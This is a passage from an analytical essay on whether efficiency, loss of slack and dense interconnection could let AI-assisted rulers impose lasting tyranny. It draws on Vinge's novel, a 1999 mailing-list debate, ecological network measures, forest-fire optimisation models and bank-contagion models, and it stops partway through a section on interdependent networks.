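# Efficiency, Resilience and Concentrated Control: Could AI Make a Tightly Connected Society a Tyranny?

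## The claim, its origin and its terms

Modern societies grow rich partly by connecting things and cutting waste. Firms hold smaller stocks, hospitals keep fewer empty beds, and one network now carries payments, messages and orders that used to travel separately. A recurring argument in science fiction, political essays and writing on artificial intelligence (AI) is that these gains carry a political risk. On this view, a society that connects and optimises everything uses up the reserves it would need to survive a shock, and becomes easier to control from a few points. Once AI can handle surveillance and enforcement, a small group could take control of such a society and perhaps keep it permanently.

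That description covers two claims, which need different evidence. The fragility claim is that a society loses resilience as it becomes more efficient and more centralised, whether or not anybody wants to rule it. Evidence from power cuts, bank failures and shortages bears on this claim. The consent claim is that a society which has already become fragile accepts central control to stay safe. Testing this claim requires evidence about what frightened populations and governments do, and whether the control they accept protects them.

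Brink Lindsey (2023) makes a version of the fragility claim in *Avoiding Scylla and Charybdis*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. He argues that economic incentives push firms and governments toward short-term efficiencies, leaving single points of failure, which are elements whose loss stops the whole system. He also argues that digital records make citizens "legible" to the authorities. Lindsey concludes that the present system is vulnerable to both tyranny and collapse. He holds that dependence on large systems contributes to both dangers, but he does not argue that one causes the other.

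The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is closer to the consent claim. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this phrase to mean a world with little preventive policing, little global governance and actors with very mixed motives. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes and criticises the hypothesis. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* extends the reasoning to galaxies, arguing that if a single rogue star system could destroy everything, punishment would come too late and surveillance would have to come first. Both arguments depend on the danger of destructive technology, and neither requires a society that has run down its reserves.

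### What the terms mean

Resilience is a system's ability to keep or recover its essential functions after a shock it was not designed for. The ecologist C. S. Holling pointed out that the word covers both returning quickly to normal after a disturbance and surviving a large change with the system's main relationships intact, even if it never goes back to where it was. A power grid that restores supply within minutes of a fallen line has the first ability, but it lacks the second if nobody can restart it after a nationwide blackout. The argument about tyranny concerns survival, and the distinction matters because a society can get better every year at smoothing out small disturbances while getting worse at surviving a large one.

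Efficiency is output per unit of resources under expected conditions. Slack is capacity that is unused in normal times but available in a crisis, such as an empty hospital ward, a second supplier, or a clerk who still knows how to do the work on paper. Interconnection is the number and strength of the links through which one part of a society affects another. A densely connected system, such as a road grid, may have no centre.

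Concentrated control is the power of one person or a small group to decide for a whole society without needing others' consent. It is tyranny when the rulers use it against the interests of the ruled, who cannot check or end it. Totalitarian rule is tyranny that also seeks to direct private life, association and belief.

Some philosophers would object that concentrated control does harm even before anyone abuses it. Lindsey quotes the political philosopher Robert Taylor on the slave of a benevolent master, who may live his whole life without interference but is still unfree because his master could interfere at any time. Under the definitions above, a ruler who could interfere but doesn't has concentrated control but is not yet a tyrant. On Taylor's view, the ruler's subjects lose their freedom as soon as he has that control.

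Centralisation, efficiency and tyranny can each occur without the others, though they often appear together in the argument. A national air-traffic service is highly centralised, with one authority directing every airliner in its airspace, but nobody calls it a tyranny, because a legislature can rewrite its rules and replace its managers. Lindsey's example of the Covid pandemic shows efficiency without a centre. Prices jumped and some goods ran short, but firms switched suppliers and retooled factories with no one in overall charge. The example also counts against any simple form of the fragility claim, since those economies were efficient and held up fairly well. North Korea shows tyranny without efficiency. One family has ruled it for three generations, through chronic shortage and a famine in the 1990s.

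### Namqem

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, set out the argument in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). The novel is set about eight thousand years from now, when civilisations rise, collapse and start again, and traders called the Qeng Ho travel between them at less than the speed of light. One of these civilisations, Namqem, is a success by almost any standard. Its automation is distributed, and its government, which the novel calls the governance, leaves management to free enterprise and individual planning. For centuries it avoids corruption and central control. Each decade it allocates resources a little better and its margins of safety shrink. Namqem's heavily populated moons have the richest networks in human space and are also a choke point. One character predicts that there will eventually be failures and that the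 governance "will have to take a direct hand".

In the novel, Namqem becomes fragile while it is still free and decentralised, through many sensible decisions that nobody coordinates. Its government turns to central control only afterwards. The novel therefore joins the two claims into a sequence. It also amends the fragility claim, since efficiency is enough to use up the margins even without central planning.

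Vinge explained the mechanism in a 1999 interview with *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society. He wanted to show how things could go wrong, without an invasion or a natural disaster, for reasonable, educated people with thousands of years of history to learn from. He blamed constant optimising, such as the use of just-in-time inventories, which continued until a small breakdown could cause all sorts of trouble. Namqem's people knew the danger and hoped to work their way out of it. Vinge added a second cause, a "creeping ossification" in which special interests use their freedom to win special rules for themselves, an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, whom the novel mentions. Together these processes brought Namqem close to the limits of its flexibility. Even the rescue by the Qeng Ho troubled Vinge, because a perfect rescue would put the society back on course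 for the same disaster.

The novel's term for direct government control is "ubiquitous law enforcement". Quotewise, a quotation site, reproduces the passage in which someone tells Pham, the novel's leading trader, that the governance has opted for it. Every embedded computer, "down to a child's rattle", has become a tool of government, and the response is, "So now they have to run everything." The site does not name the society, but the word "governance" and Pham's presence fit Namqem. Vinge also took the idea seriously outside fiction. Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, the slides for a talk to a conference of computing professionals, includes ubiquitous law enforcement as one of four scenarios for the future. He had presented the scenario in 1996 at a conference on computers, freedom and privacy, and he wrote that he had "waved [his] hands at" it in the novel. It assumed a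 few more years of improving hardware and some "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software. He had also warned that the government might come to own a piece of every cheap processor and collect taxes through it, while appearing less invasive than before.

David Brin (2015), another science fiction writer, credits Vinge with the idea in *Omniveillance and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement* but disputes what follows from it. He argues that total surveillance does not by itself create Big Brother, because the outcome depends on whether citizens can watch the people who watch them and hold them to account. This fits the definition of tyranny given above, which depends on whether the ruled can check their rulers. It leaves open how citizens could do so when the government controls every device they own.

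Readers have also disagreed about the order of events. The computer scientist John Regehr, in *Sensor Network Technology in Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky*, says one of the book's larger messages is that cheap sensors let a government watch everyone, that such a government becomes a police state, and that the police state ends in "societal collapse or worse". On this reading control causes the collapse, whereas in Vinge's account of Namqem the society loses its margins first. The two can be reconciled if a brittle society turns to total control and the control then destroys it, but in that case the control would not last.

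Namqem is fictional, so it is not evidence about real societies. Vinge told *Prometheus* that it was partly a narrative device and that he did not know whether its lesson was true. In 2005 he advised distrusting any single grand projection and working out several credible scenarios. Namqem is also difficult to apply to the present because Vinge's pessimism was conditional on technology levelling off, and in the novel, as Regehr notes, artificial intelligence is one of the "failed dreams" that humanity has given up on. Namqem can illustrate how reserves disappear and why a government might then try to run everything, but not what AI would add.

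### The exchange of 1999

Some of the best early criticism came from a thread titled *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky* on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological futures. The programmer Hal Finney (1999) thought the one fall that the novel shows in detail was a software failure, in which overly complex protocols had accumulated so many bugs that they were bringing the whole system to a halt. In an interview later that year, Vinge emphasised optimisation and ossification. The two readings are compatible up to a point, since bad software can do that much damage in a society without margins.

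Wei Dai (1999), a computer engineer, proposed a more general theory to explain why the novel's civilisations grow so slowly. He suggested that Vinge's central assumption was that no stable form of social organisation is possible in that part of space, or that any stable form is too hard to discover. In his account, even the best arrangements become less stable as a civilisation develops, until it collapses catastrophically. Governments therefore try to delay the collapse by restricting economic growth and research into destabilising technologies. This is also a form of the consent claim, in which people accept control to postpone a collapse.

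The economist Robin Hanson (1999) replied the next day that the theory did not explain why the "no organization" organisation should fail. The novel's humans are spread across thousands of stars with only weak ties, through trade, and those ties do not seem to threaten humanity as a whole. Hanson asked why a single solar system could not break up into thousands of places, each organised internally and only loosely tied to the rest. Dai had mentioned biological weapons as a cause of total collapse. Hanson replied that if trading ships can keep a plague from spreading between stars, places within one system should be able to use the same methods.

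Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), later a founder of the field of AI safety, answered within hours. He wrote that where high bandwidth is possible, more efficient forms of organisation will outcompete any attempt to copy the loose galactic arrangement on one planet. He compared this to a civilisation optimising away its spare room, and wrote that "the shortsighted approach always outcompetes." He thought the Qeng Ho escape this because they are so few and widely scattered that they have no commons to ruin larger than a single ship. He also argued that distance protects against plagues, because a disease spreads throughout a star system before anyone can impose a quarantine, while a voyage between stars lasts long enough for the disease to become apparent.

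Hanson's question of whether people can have the benefits of connection and still keep the breaks between the parts matters more than its setting suggests. Yudkowsky's answer is a strong account of the pressure against doing so, but the word "always" is its weak point.

*Studies On Slack*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a clear mechanism for the pressure and shows where it can fail. It imagines a planet where a solar flare strikes once an eon and kills every animal except those with a magnetic shield. The shield raises an animal's energy needs by 1 per cent, so between flares the unshielded animals outcompete the shielded ones. If this meant 1 per cent fewer offspring in each generation, two populations that began equal would have a ratio of about 37 shielded animals to 100 unshielded after a hundred generations, and less than 1 to 100 after five hundred.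 By the time the flare comes, almost no animals have a shield, although all would be better off if they all had one.

Alexander mentions in passing one remedy, an "Evolution Czar" who could order all the animals to carry shields. This illustrates the consent claim, because competition has removed the protection and an authority with power over everybody looks like the obvious way to restore it. His essay spends longer on another remedy, competition on two levels. Cells in a body, employees in a firm and researchers in a university all live under rules that limit competition among them, and bodies, firms and universities with better rules tend to do better. Academic tenure, for example, is slack that a university grants in the hope of gaining from it. Slack can survive if the groups that protect it outdo the groups that do not, and do so before the flare. The second condition is hard to meet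 for a rare disaster that no group has yet lived through. Speaking in 2005 of the world's dependence on semiconductors, Vinge said that people are happy to ignore a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify when the behaviour that creates it keeps bringing greater rewards.

### The argument in five premises

Showing how fragility could lead to lasting tyranny requires explaining what used to limit tyrants. Charles Stross, also a science fiction writer, offered an explanation in his 2002 essay *The Panopticon Singularity*. He wrote that earlier police states "were limited by manpower". Human surveillance needs watchers, watchers need managers, and beyond a certain size the organisation starts to deplete the labour force that the state depends on. An automated network can grow by adding machines. Concentration also makes surveillance easier, because most traffic passes through a few large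 providers, and whoever monitors them doesn't need to monitor each user.

Several of the tools that Stross listed are now in ordinary use. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier, 2026) cites a report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its AI-based surveillance of immigrants, journalists, protesters and others, including through facial recognition and social media monitoring. Schneier argues that the real aim is often social control. This evidence tells us more about how much a government can see than about whether it can do without the people who act on what it sees.

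Put together from these sources, the argument has five premises:

1. Optimisation removes reserves. In every year without a crisis slack looks like waste, and competition and tight budgets turn it into output.
2. Interconnection spreads failure and creates points of control. It permits cascades, failures that spread from part to part through the links between them. It also produces chokepoints, through which so much passes that whoever holds one can cut others off.
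3. Two limits used to restrain central rule. Rulers could not know enough about the societies they governed, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued of central planners, and they needed soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse.
4. AI loosens both limits, by making sense of more information than any bureaucracy could read and by doing work for which rulers used to need willing people.
5. The result could be lasting, and bad enough to count as a catastrophe. In the extreme case it would be a lock-in, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to change for a very long time.

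The premises depend on each other less than they seem to. The first two could be true in a world without AI, where they would describe a society at risk of collapse but without a tyrant. The third and fourth could be true of a society with ample reserves, where a small group might still seize power. The two pairs are connected either by the chokepoints in premise 2, which a would-be ruler can use, or by the consent claim. The list omits the consent claim because the argument works without it. Tyranny is easier to establish if a frightened population hands over power, but a group that already controls the chokepoints may not need the population's consent.

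Premise 5 is hard to reconcile with the first two. If societies that are optimised and tightly connected break under shocks, a tyranny built on one has the same weakness, and ubiquitous law enforcement adds another system that everything depends on. Vinge recognised this difficulty when he told *Prometheus* that utopias might be hard to sustain once technology stopped advancing, then immediately added that "a tyranny's hard to sustain too".

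## How optimisation removes reserves against shocks

The first premise is that optimisation turns slack into output until little is left for a crisis. Testing this requires a measure of a system's reserves. *Quantifying sustainability* (Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues, 2009), a theoretical ecology paper, proposes one for any network through which something flows, such as carbon in a swamp or money in an economy. This measure is the most exact statement of the premise available, and its faults are also instructive.

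### Ascendency and reserve

The measure starts from flows. T_ij is the amount that passes from part i to part j in a given time, such as the biomass that a predator takes from its prey in a year. All the flows together make up the total throughput, T. Out_i is everything that leaves part i, and In_j is everything that enters part j. Three quantities follow, each a sum over all pairs of parts:

- Capacity: C = −Σ T_ij log(T_ij / T)
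- Ascendency: A = Σ T_ij log(T_ij × T / (Out_i × In_j))
- Reserve: Φ = −Σ T_ij log(T_ij² / (Out_i × In_j))

Ascendency (A) is the ordered part of the network. It is high when a unit's starting point predicts where it will arrive. Reserve (Φ) is the uncertainty that remains, and it is high when a unit could take any of several routes. Capacity (C) is the sum of the two, C = A + Φ.

Suppose two warehouses supply two shops with a total of 100 crates a day. If each warehouse sends its 50 crates to its own shop, A is 100 (with logarithms to base 2) and Φ is 0. If each warehouse sends 25 crates to each shop, A is 0 and Φ is 200. The shops receive 100 crates either way, so ascendency is not the same as efficiency in the sense of output per unit of resources, although the two often rise together when managers close the costlier routes. Reserve is also not quite the same as slack. A route that the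 warehouses keep ready but never use is slack, but it adds nothing to Φ because it carries no flow. Ulanowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their reserve is a property of the network's structure and not a store of anything.

To find the best balance between order and reserve, they use a fitness curve, F = −e·a·ln(a), where a = A/C is the share of the capacity that is ordered. F is 0 when the network is all order (a = 1), approaches 0 when it has almost none, and peaks at 1 when a = 1/e, or about 0.37. On this view, a system can fail through too little order as well as too little reserve.

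Nothing in ecology requires the peak to be at 1/e. It falls there because of the formula, as Ulanowicz and colleagues admit, so they add an adjustable number, β, and replace a with a^β. The peak then moves to a = e^(−1/β), and a β above 1 shifts it towards more order. To choose β they turned to data on real food webs, all of which fall within what they call a "window of vitality". Each part of a real web has between 1 and about 3.01 effective links, and a typical unit of carbon or energy passes through between 2 and about 4.5 effective levels. They took the middle of this window as the likeliest place for a sustainable system, which puts the peak at a = 0.4596 and gives β = 1.288. (The paper prints the midpoint for links as 1.25, but only a value of about 2 produces that result.)

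This is a weak basis for an optimum. Three sides of the window have a theoretical explanation. With fewer than one link per part, for example, the web falls into separate pieces. But the fourth side, the limit of 4.5 levels, is more or less arbitrary, and moving it would move the peak. The data also come from existing ecosystems and don't show that ecosystems outside the window collapsed.

The choice of β can reverse the advice. Cone Spring, a small, much-studied ecosystem, has a ratio of 0.418. With β at 1.288, it is below the peak and can safely become more streamlined, but with β at 1, it is already past the peak and should add minor routes. Ulanowicz and colleagues concede that β may not differ from 1, since newer and more detailed food-web data give lower ratios. In that case, they write, their optimum is too high to serve as an early enough warning.

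### Prawns and alligators

Their worked example comes from the cypress wetlands of south Florida, where carbon passes from freshwater prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes. They consider these routes in isolation from the rest of the food web and compare three states. In the table, throughput is in milligrams of carbon per square metre per year, and A and Φ are in that unit multiplied by bits. The ratio and the two fitness scores are calculated from the published figures.

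| State | T | A | Φ | a | F (β = 1) | F (β = 1.288) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes | 102.6 | 53.9 | 121.3 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Fish route only | 121.8 | 100.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Turtles and snakes only, after the fish die | 99.7 | 44.5 | 68.2 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The route through the fish wastes the least. If it crowds out the others, throughput rises by 19 per cent and ascendency nearly doubles, but no reserve is left. A virus that killed the fish would then cut off the alligators. If the turtles and snakes were still there, the same virus would reduce throughput by only 3 per cent, because they could take over most of what the fish had carried. The 3 per cent figure is a supposition. Ulanowicz and colleagues say only that the other predators might make up the loss, and they chose extreme cases to make the point clear.

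This illustrates premise 1 well, because the single route looks better in every year without a virus and its disadvantage appears only when a virus comes.

The fitness score does much worse. With β at 1, F is about 0.99 before the fish die and about 1.00 afterwards, although the reserve has fallen by 44 per cent and it would now take one fewer disaster to starve the alligators. With the fitted β the error is larger, since F rises from 0.90 to 0.98. Ulanowicz and colleagues also define a robustness score, R, which multiplies F by throughput, but this doesn't fix the problem. With β at 1, R falls only from 101 to 99, and with the fitted β it rises from 93 to 98. Because F depends only on a ratio, a system that loses some of its order and much of its reserve can end up closer to the "ideal" balance than before. The amount of reserve, Φ, is a better guide to what the swamp has lost, but nobody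 has said how much Φ is enough.

In the same table, the amounts of ascendency and reserve both fall when the fish die, and both would rise if the fish came back. This counts against a stronger claim. *Quantifying economic sustainability* (Goerner, Lietaer and Ulanowicz, 2009) applies the swamp figures to economics and argues that "the streamlining that increases efficiency automatically reduces resilience". Ascendency and reserve have to move in opposite directions only when they are measured as shares of capacity, because the two shares add up to a fixed total. A society can gain both order and reserve by adding a good new route, and it gives up reserve for order only when it closes an old one.

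### Forests and firebreaks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle describe how a system designed for high output despite known hazards becomes very sensitive to hazards that nobody designed for. They demonstrate this with a toy forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark is more likely to land in some cells than in others. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree that it can reach through neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over the places where a spark might land.

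If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until separate clumps join into one mass that spans the forest. Beyond this critical density, extra trees mainly make fires bigger, and the yield falls towards zero. Carlson and Doyle then used an algorithm that adds one tree at a time, always in the cell where it raises the expected yield most. The yield kept rising past the critical density and exceeded 0.9. The trees in this forest stand in compact blocks separated by firebreaks of empty cells, and the blocks are larger where sparks are rarer.

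These large blocks are safe only while the pattern of sparks stays the same. If a forest is designed for sparks concentrated in one area but they fall evenly across the grid, the probability of a fire increases in proportion to its size, so a fire of 200 cells is twice as likely as a fire of 100. One stray tree in a firebreak also lets a fire spread to the next block. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, but it yields far less.

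A firebreak is slack, because the land earns nothing in a year without fire, but the optimiser keeps it. The forest therefore has reserves, and it is fragile because they are all where past fires have been. This changes premise 1, since optimisation in Carlson and Doyle's model also moves reserves towards the shocks that somebody expects. Something similar may happen in the body with age. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models an immune system in which memory cells, tuned to past infections, gradually replace the naive cells that could respond to new ones, making the system better at fighting common diseases but worse at fighting rare ones.

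Calling a system resilient therefore means little unless we name the shock. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) define a property of a system as robust only with respect to a stated set of disturbances. They give the example of the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two flight computers in case one broke. The main computer crashed shortly after launch and control switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The backup was a reserve against faulty hardware but not against faulty software. The fault was in code left over from Ariane 4 that this phase of the flight did not need. Deleting that code as waste would have removed the fault, so cutting idle parts does not always remove a reserve.

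Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not represent any real system and has at best a remote connection with forestry. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) report in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that the number of fires above a given size falls off with an exponent of −3/2 in the two-dimensional model. Measurements of actual forest fires give −1/2, so very large fires are much more common than the model implies. The model supports a claim about what optimisation can do, but not an estimate of how often it does so.

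### Planning for worse fires

Newman and colleagues also make the best objection to the premise that Carlson and Doyle's forester cares only about the average yield. Under that premise, losing the whole forest is exactly ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, and few owners would agree. Newman and colleagues gave the forester a utility function, u = (1 − s)^α / α, where s is the share of the forest that burns. When α is 1, this is the original problem. As α falls, large losses weigh more heavily, and below zero the forester will do anything to avoid losing everything.

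On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, maximising the average gave a mean yield of 0.904. A cautious forester with α at −3 got 0.900, and a very cautious one with α at −5 got 0.888. With this caution, total losses disappeared and other very large fires became much rarer. The cautious foresters are also optimising, but they keep more reserve where it matters because they have a different goal. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents the combination of robustness and fragility as inevitable in systems like these. The cautious forests suggest that the worst consequences of this combination are partly a choice, and in this model avoiding them lowered the mean yield only slightly.

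This reply has two limits. Caution gives up little in this particular forest, but Newman and colleagues note that it could give up more in other models or with more expensive firebreaks. They also tested the cautious forest only against the sparks it was designed for. They conjecture but do not show that it would also do better under a new pattern of sparks, because its largest blocks are smaller.

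Forestry researchers now plan for a range of futures. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026) simulates 30 years of growth under two climate scenarios, with outcomes from no fire to very severe fire, and looks for the mix of management regimes with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret means how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the future that occurs. This method keeps reserves that a plan for the average year would sell off. But someone must still decide which futures are possible, and resilience concerns shocks outside that range. Unlike a better forecast, a firebreak helps with such shocks because it limits the damage however the fire started.

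Optimising average performance, or planning for only a short list of expected shocks, uses up reserves, but optimisation as such does not. Decision-makers choose such narrow goals partly because they often don't bear the whole loss from a shock.

### One owner or many

*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides the forest among owners who each maximise the yield of their own plot and ignore the fires they pass on to their neighbours. It starts with a single line of cells, where lightning is equally likely to strike any cell and planting is free. With 10,000 cells, a single owner leaves a gap about every 100 trees. If every cell has a different owner, the unbroken runs of trees are at least 5,000 cells long. Each owner compares the value of one tree with the risk to that tree, and nobody counts the damage from joining two long runs. Reserves disappear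 in the same way on Vinge's Namqem.

Vorobeychik and colleagues found a less bleak result on a square grid of 128 by 128 cells, where they varied the number of owners from 1 to 16,384 and concentrated the lightning around one corner. A single owner crowds his firebreaks into that corner and plants almost everything else. With 16 or 64 owners, each builds breaks on his own land because he cannot rely on his neighbours, and neighbours often end up building breaks jointly. A central planner would consider many of these breaks misplaced, yet the total yield stays fairly close to the best possible. When the researchers moved the centre of the lightning to a random spot, the seemingly wasted breaks became useful, and forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners suffered much less than the single owner's forest.

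Dividing the forest among more owners also made the largest fires steadily larger. With 4,096 owners, each holding a square of four cells, a firebreak was no longer worth the land it took up except near the centre of the lightning strikes. Where planting was free, the value of the whole forest fell almost to nothing.

These results come from simulations with approximate solutions, in which the owners cannot sign contracts, buy insurance or pass laws. They still show two different ways of losing reserves, which premise 1 does not distinguish. A single planner puts the reserves in the wrong place for a new shock, while many very small owners stop keeping any.

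### Evidence from trade

In *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks*, Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2013) applied the ecological measure to six international networks, including oil trade, iron and steel trade, and foreign investment. They concluded that, by comparison with natural ecosystems, these networks could become more efficient without becoming less robust. If so, the world economy has more reserve than it needs, and the danger described in premise 1 is distant.

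That conclusion depends on the fitness curve, though. A network with a ratio below the peak scores higher as it becomes more ordered, which is also why the swamp looks healthier after its fish have died. A later paper, *Network structure impacts global commodity trade growth and resilience* (Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and Fath, 2017), comes closer to a test. It examined United Nations data on world trade in 97 classes of goods from 1996 to 2012, measuring efficiency as ascendency per unit of trade and redundancy as reserve per unit of trade. It then compared each network's average growth in the three years before the 2009 recession with its average growth in the three years after.

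The more efficient networks grew faster over the whole period (a correlation of 0.28), but they came out of the recession worse (a correlation of −0.36 between efficiency beforehand and the change in growth). Among the 49 networks whose growth fell, those with more redundancy lost less. Neither efficiency nor redundancy made a detectable difference among the 46 whose growth rose. Most of these networks were on the redundant side of the curve, where more efficiency should have improved their balance, but the more efficient ones did worse after 2009. This supports the premise and counts against the curve.

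The support is modest. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation, and this one comes from a single recession and concerns trade growth, not whether anyone went without food or medicine. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact. The efficient networks tended to grow faster, and subtracting earlier growth from later growth makes fast growers look worse even if they merely return to the average. Kharrazi and colleagues describe their results as correlations and leave causes to future work.

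They also found that redundancy had no significant relation to long-term growth and a weak positive relation to growth over three to seven years. If reserves steadily reduced output, as the premise assumes, the redundant networks should have grown more slowly. Perhaps a second supplier adds little cost when it is also the customer's cheapest source for part of the year. In any case, competition will not necessarily remove a reserve that covers its own costs. The reserves at risk are those that earn nothing until a crisis, such as empty hospital wards.

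### From food webs to societies

Ulanowicz and colleagues ask how well their analysis applies to economies, "if at all". They think it reasonable to assume that similar dynamics are at work and that nature has had time to solve problems that economies still face. This analogy is weak because food webs have had a very long time in which badly balanced arrangements could disappear, while modern economies are few, young and constantly changing, and no comparable process has sorted them. On the other hand, people can plan reserves in a way that animals in a food web cannot, as when a health ministry decides to keep spare beds. The firms that switched suppliers during the Covid pandemic also created routes that no map of earlier flows would have shown.

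*An Extended Model for Ecological Robustness to Capture Power System Resilience* (2023) nonetheless adapts the measure to electricity grids, where engineers can at least check it against simulated failures. In trade research, however, models that follow a disruption over time have become the mainstream approach, according to *Comprehensive Resilience Assessment of Global Staple Food Trade Networks*, which says that fixed measures of structure cannot fully capture how networks respond under stress. Kharrazi and colleagues add that the ecological measure does not distinguish one kind of shock from another, and that it may be neither possible nor desirable to prescribe an ideal value for a human economy.

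The premise does not depend on the analogy with ecosystems. A system with only one route fails when that route fails, whether it is a swamp, a warehouse or a hospital. The result about firebreaks likewise depends only on someone designing for expected hazards. There is no number that marks the point at which a society becomes too efficient, although the analogy was supposed to provide one.

Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. People who optimise for average or familiar conditions tend to cut the reserves that earn nothing in normal times, or to put them where the last shock struck, especially when others will bear much of the loss. Efficiency alone does not make a society fragile, and in at least one model avoiding ruin lowers output by a percentage point or two. Someone has to accept that lower output, but the model of a divided forest only partly supports the idea that this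 requires a central authority to make everyone keep their firebreaks. Owners with a single cell each ruin the forest, but 16 or 64 owners keep most of the yield and cope better than a single owner when lightning starts striking elsewhere.

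## When connections absorb a shock and when they spread it

A reserve in one place can protect another place only if something connects the two. Premise 2 begins with the claim that interconnection spreads failure, but links can also prevent it. A town with a single power station goes dark when the station breaks down, unless it can borrow power over a line from the next town. If the next town then runs short too, the same line can cause a blackout in both. Economists have worked out quite precisely when links between banks, which constantly lend to one another, stop absorbing shocks and start spreading them.

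### Five banks

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, model n banks that have borrowed from one another. In a normal year, each bank earns a from its investments and owes v to depositors and other outsiders, who are paid first. Its slack is a − v. Each bank also owes the other banks a total of y, and they owe it the same amount. Then one bank's earnings fall by ε. If it can't pay all its debts, it fails and loses its long-term investment, and its creditor banks divide whatever remains after the outsiders are paid. Those banks may then fail too.

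If the debts between banks are large enough for failures to spread, the effect of a loss depends on whether it exceeds the banks' combined slack, ε* = n(a − v), where n is the number of banks and a − v is the slack of each. When the loss is smaller than this, the safest network is the complete one, in which every bank owes an equal sum to every other, and the most dangerous is a ring, in which each bank owes all its interbank debt to the next. When the loss is larger, every bank fails in both networks, and clusters of banks with only weak ties between them do better.

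Suppose five banks each earn 12, owe 10 to depositors and owe 20 to other banks, so each has slack of 2 and the threshold is 10. One bank then loses 7. In the ring, it can pay the next bank only 15 of the 20 it owes. The second bank adds its slack and pays 17, the third pays 19, and the fourth can pay in full, so three banks fail. In the complete network, the first bank also has 15 left to pay, but four creditors share the shortfall. Each receives 3.75 instead of 5, a loss of 1.25 that its slack can cover, so only the first bank fails.

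If the bank loses 11, each creditor in the complete network is at first short by 2.25, slightly more than its slack. All four therefore pay one another less, which increases each shortfall until every bank has failed and the four are paying only 8 of the 20 they owe. Splitting the banks into separate groups of two and three would have confined the failures to one group.

| Network | Banks failing after a loss of 7 | Depositors' loss | Banks failing after a loss of 11 | Depositors' loss |
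|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Separate groups of 2 and 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 7 or 5 |

Dividing banks into separate groups protects the other banks by leaving more of the loss with the failed bank's own depositors, which matters to anyone who wants to recommend separation. Although the depositors might disagree, Acemoglu and colleagues treat this as an advantage because the original loss is the same whoever bears it, while each further bank failure destroys another investment. A quarantine similarly protects the rest of a country but leaves the quarantined town worse off.

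Because the threshold is the banks' total slack, premises 1 and 2 reinforce each other. If all five banks cut their slack from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 5, and the loss of 7 that brought down one bank in the complete network now brings down all five. When p banks suffer losses at once, the threshold for each loss falls to n(a − v)/p, so even with the original slack of 2, two losses of 7 bring down all five. Dense links are the best arrangement for all but the largest shocks when slack is ample, but they are dangerous when it is thin.

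The sharp threshold comes partly from the nature of debt, since a bank either pays in full or fails. If a failing bank can recover something by selling its investments piecemeal, the change from safe to dangerous is more gradual. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when losses and gains pass along in proportion, as in some models of industries that supply one another, the density of the links makes no difference. The outcome depends instead on how unevenly industries rely on particular suppliers. The formula therefore doesn't apply to a whole society, but the reasoning behind it applies more widely, because any group that shares its reserves can run out of them together.

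### Why more links can stop a cascade

In the bank model, a large shock does the damage. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) examines how a very small shock can bring down a large system that has survived many similar ones. In this model, each part of a network has k neighbours and fails once a fraction φ of them have failed. Watts also meant the model to apply to fashions and new technologies, where "failing" means adopting. A part is vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail, which happens when k is at most 1/φ. If φ is one fifth, for example, parts with up to five neighbours are vulnerable.

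A single failure can spread through a very large network only if the vulnerable parts form a connected cluster that extends throughout it. For a random network, this happens when

Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z

where p_k is the share of parts with k links, ρ_k is the chance that such a part is vulnerable, and z is the average number of links. With φ at one fifth for every part, the condition holds when z is between about 1.02 and 5.8. Below that range the network is in pieces, so a failure has nowhere to go. Above it, most parts have too many healthy neighbours for one failure to matter.

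Adding links can therefore make a network safer. But Watts found that just below the upper limit, cascades are very rare but enormous, and the shocks that start them look no different from other shocks. A society in this position would have a long record of coping with small failures, and that record would be poor evidence of its safety. The upper limit also applies only to small initial failures, so a network too dense for one failure to set off a cascade can still suffer one if many parts fail together.

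The model's most important assumption is that a part's neighbours can stand in for one another. This is true of a shop with ten suppliers of flour, which can stay open if it loses one. But if a factory needs ten different components, each from a different supplier, every additional supplier is one more whose failure would stop production.

### Two networks that need each other

In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a model in which the links between two networks are requirements of this second kind. Each node in the first network is paired with one in the second, and each needs the other to function, as a power station might need a control computer that runs on its electricity. When some nodes in the first network fail at random, others lose their connection to the main body of the network and fail too. The partners of all these nodes then fail, which disconnects more of the second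 network, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

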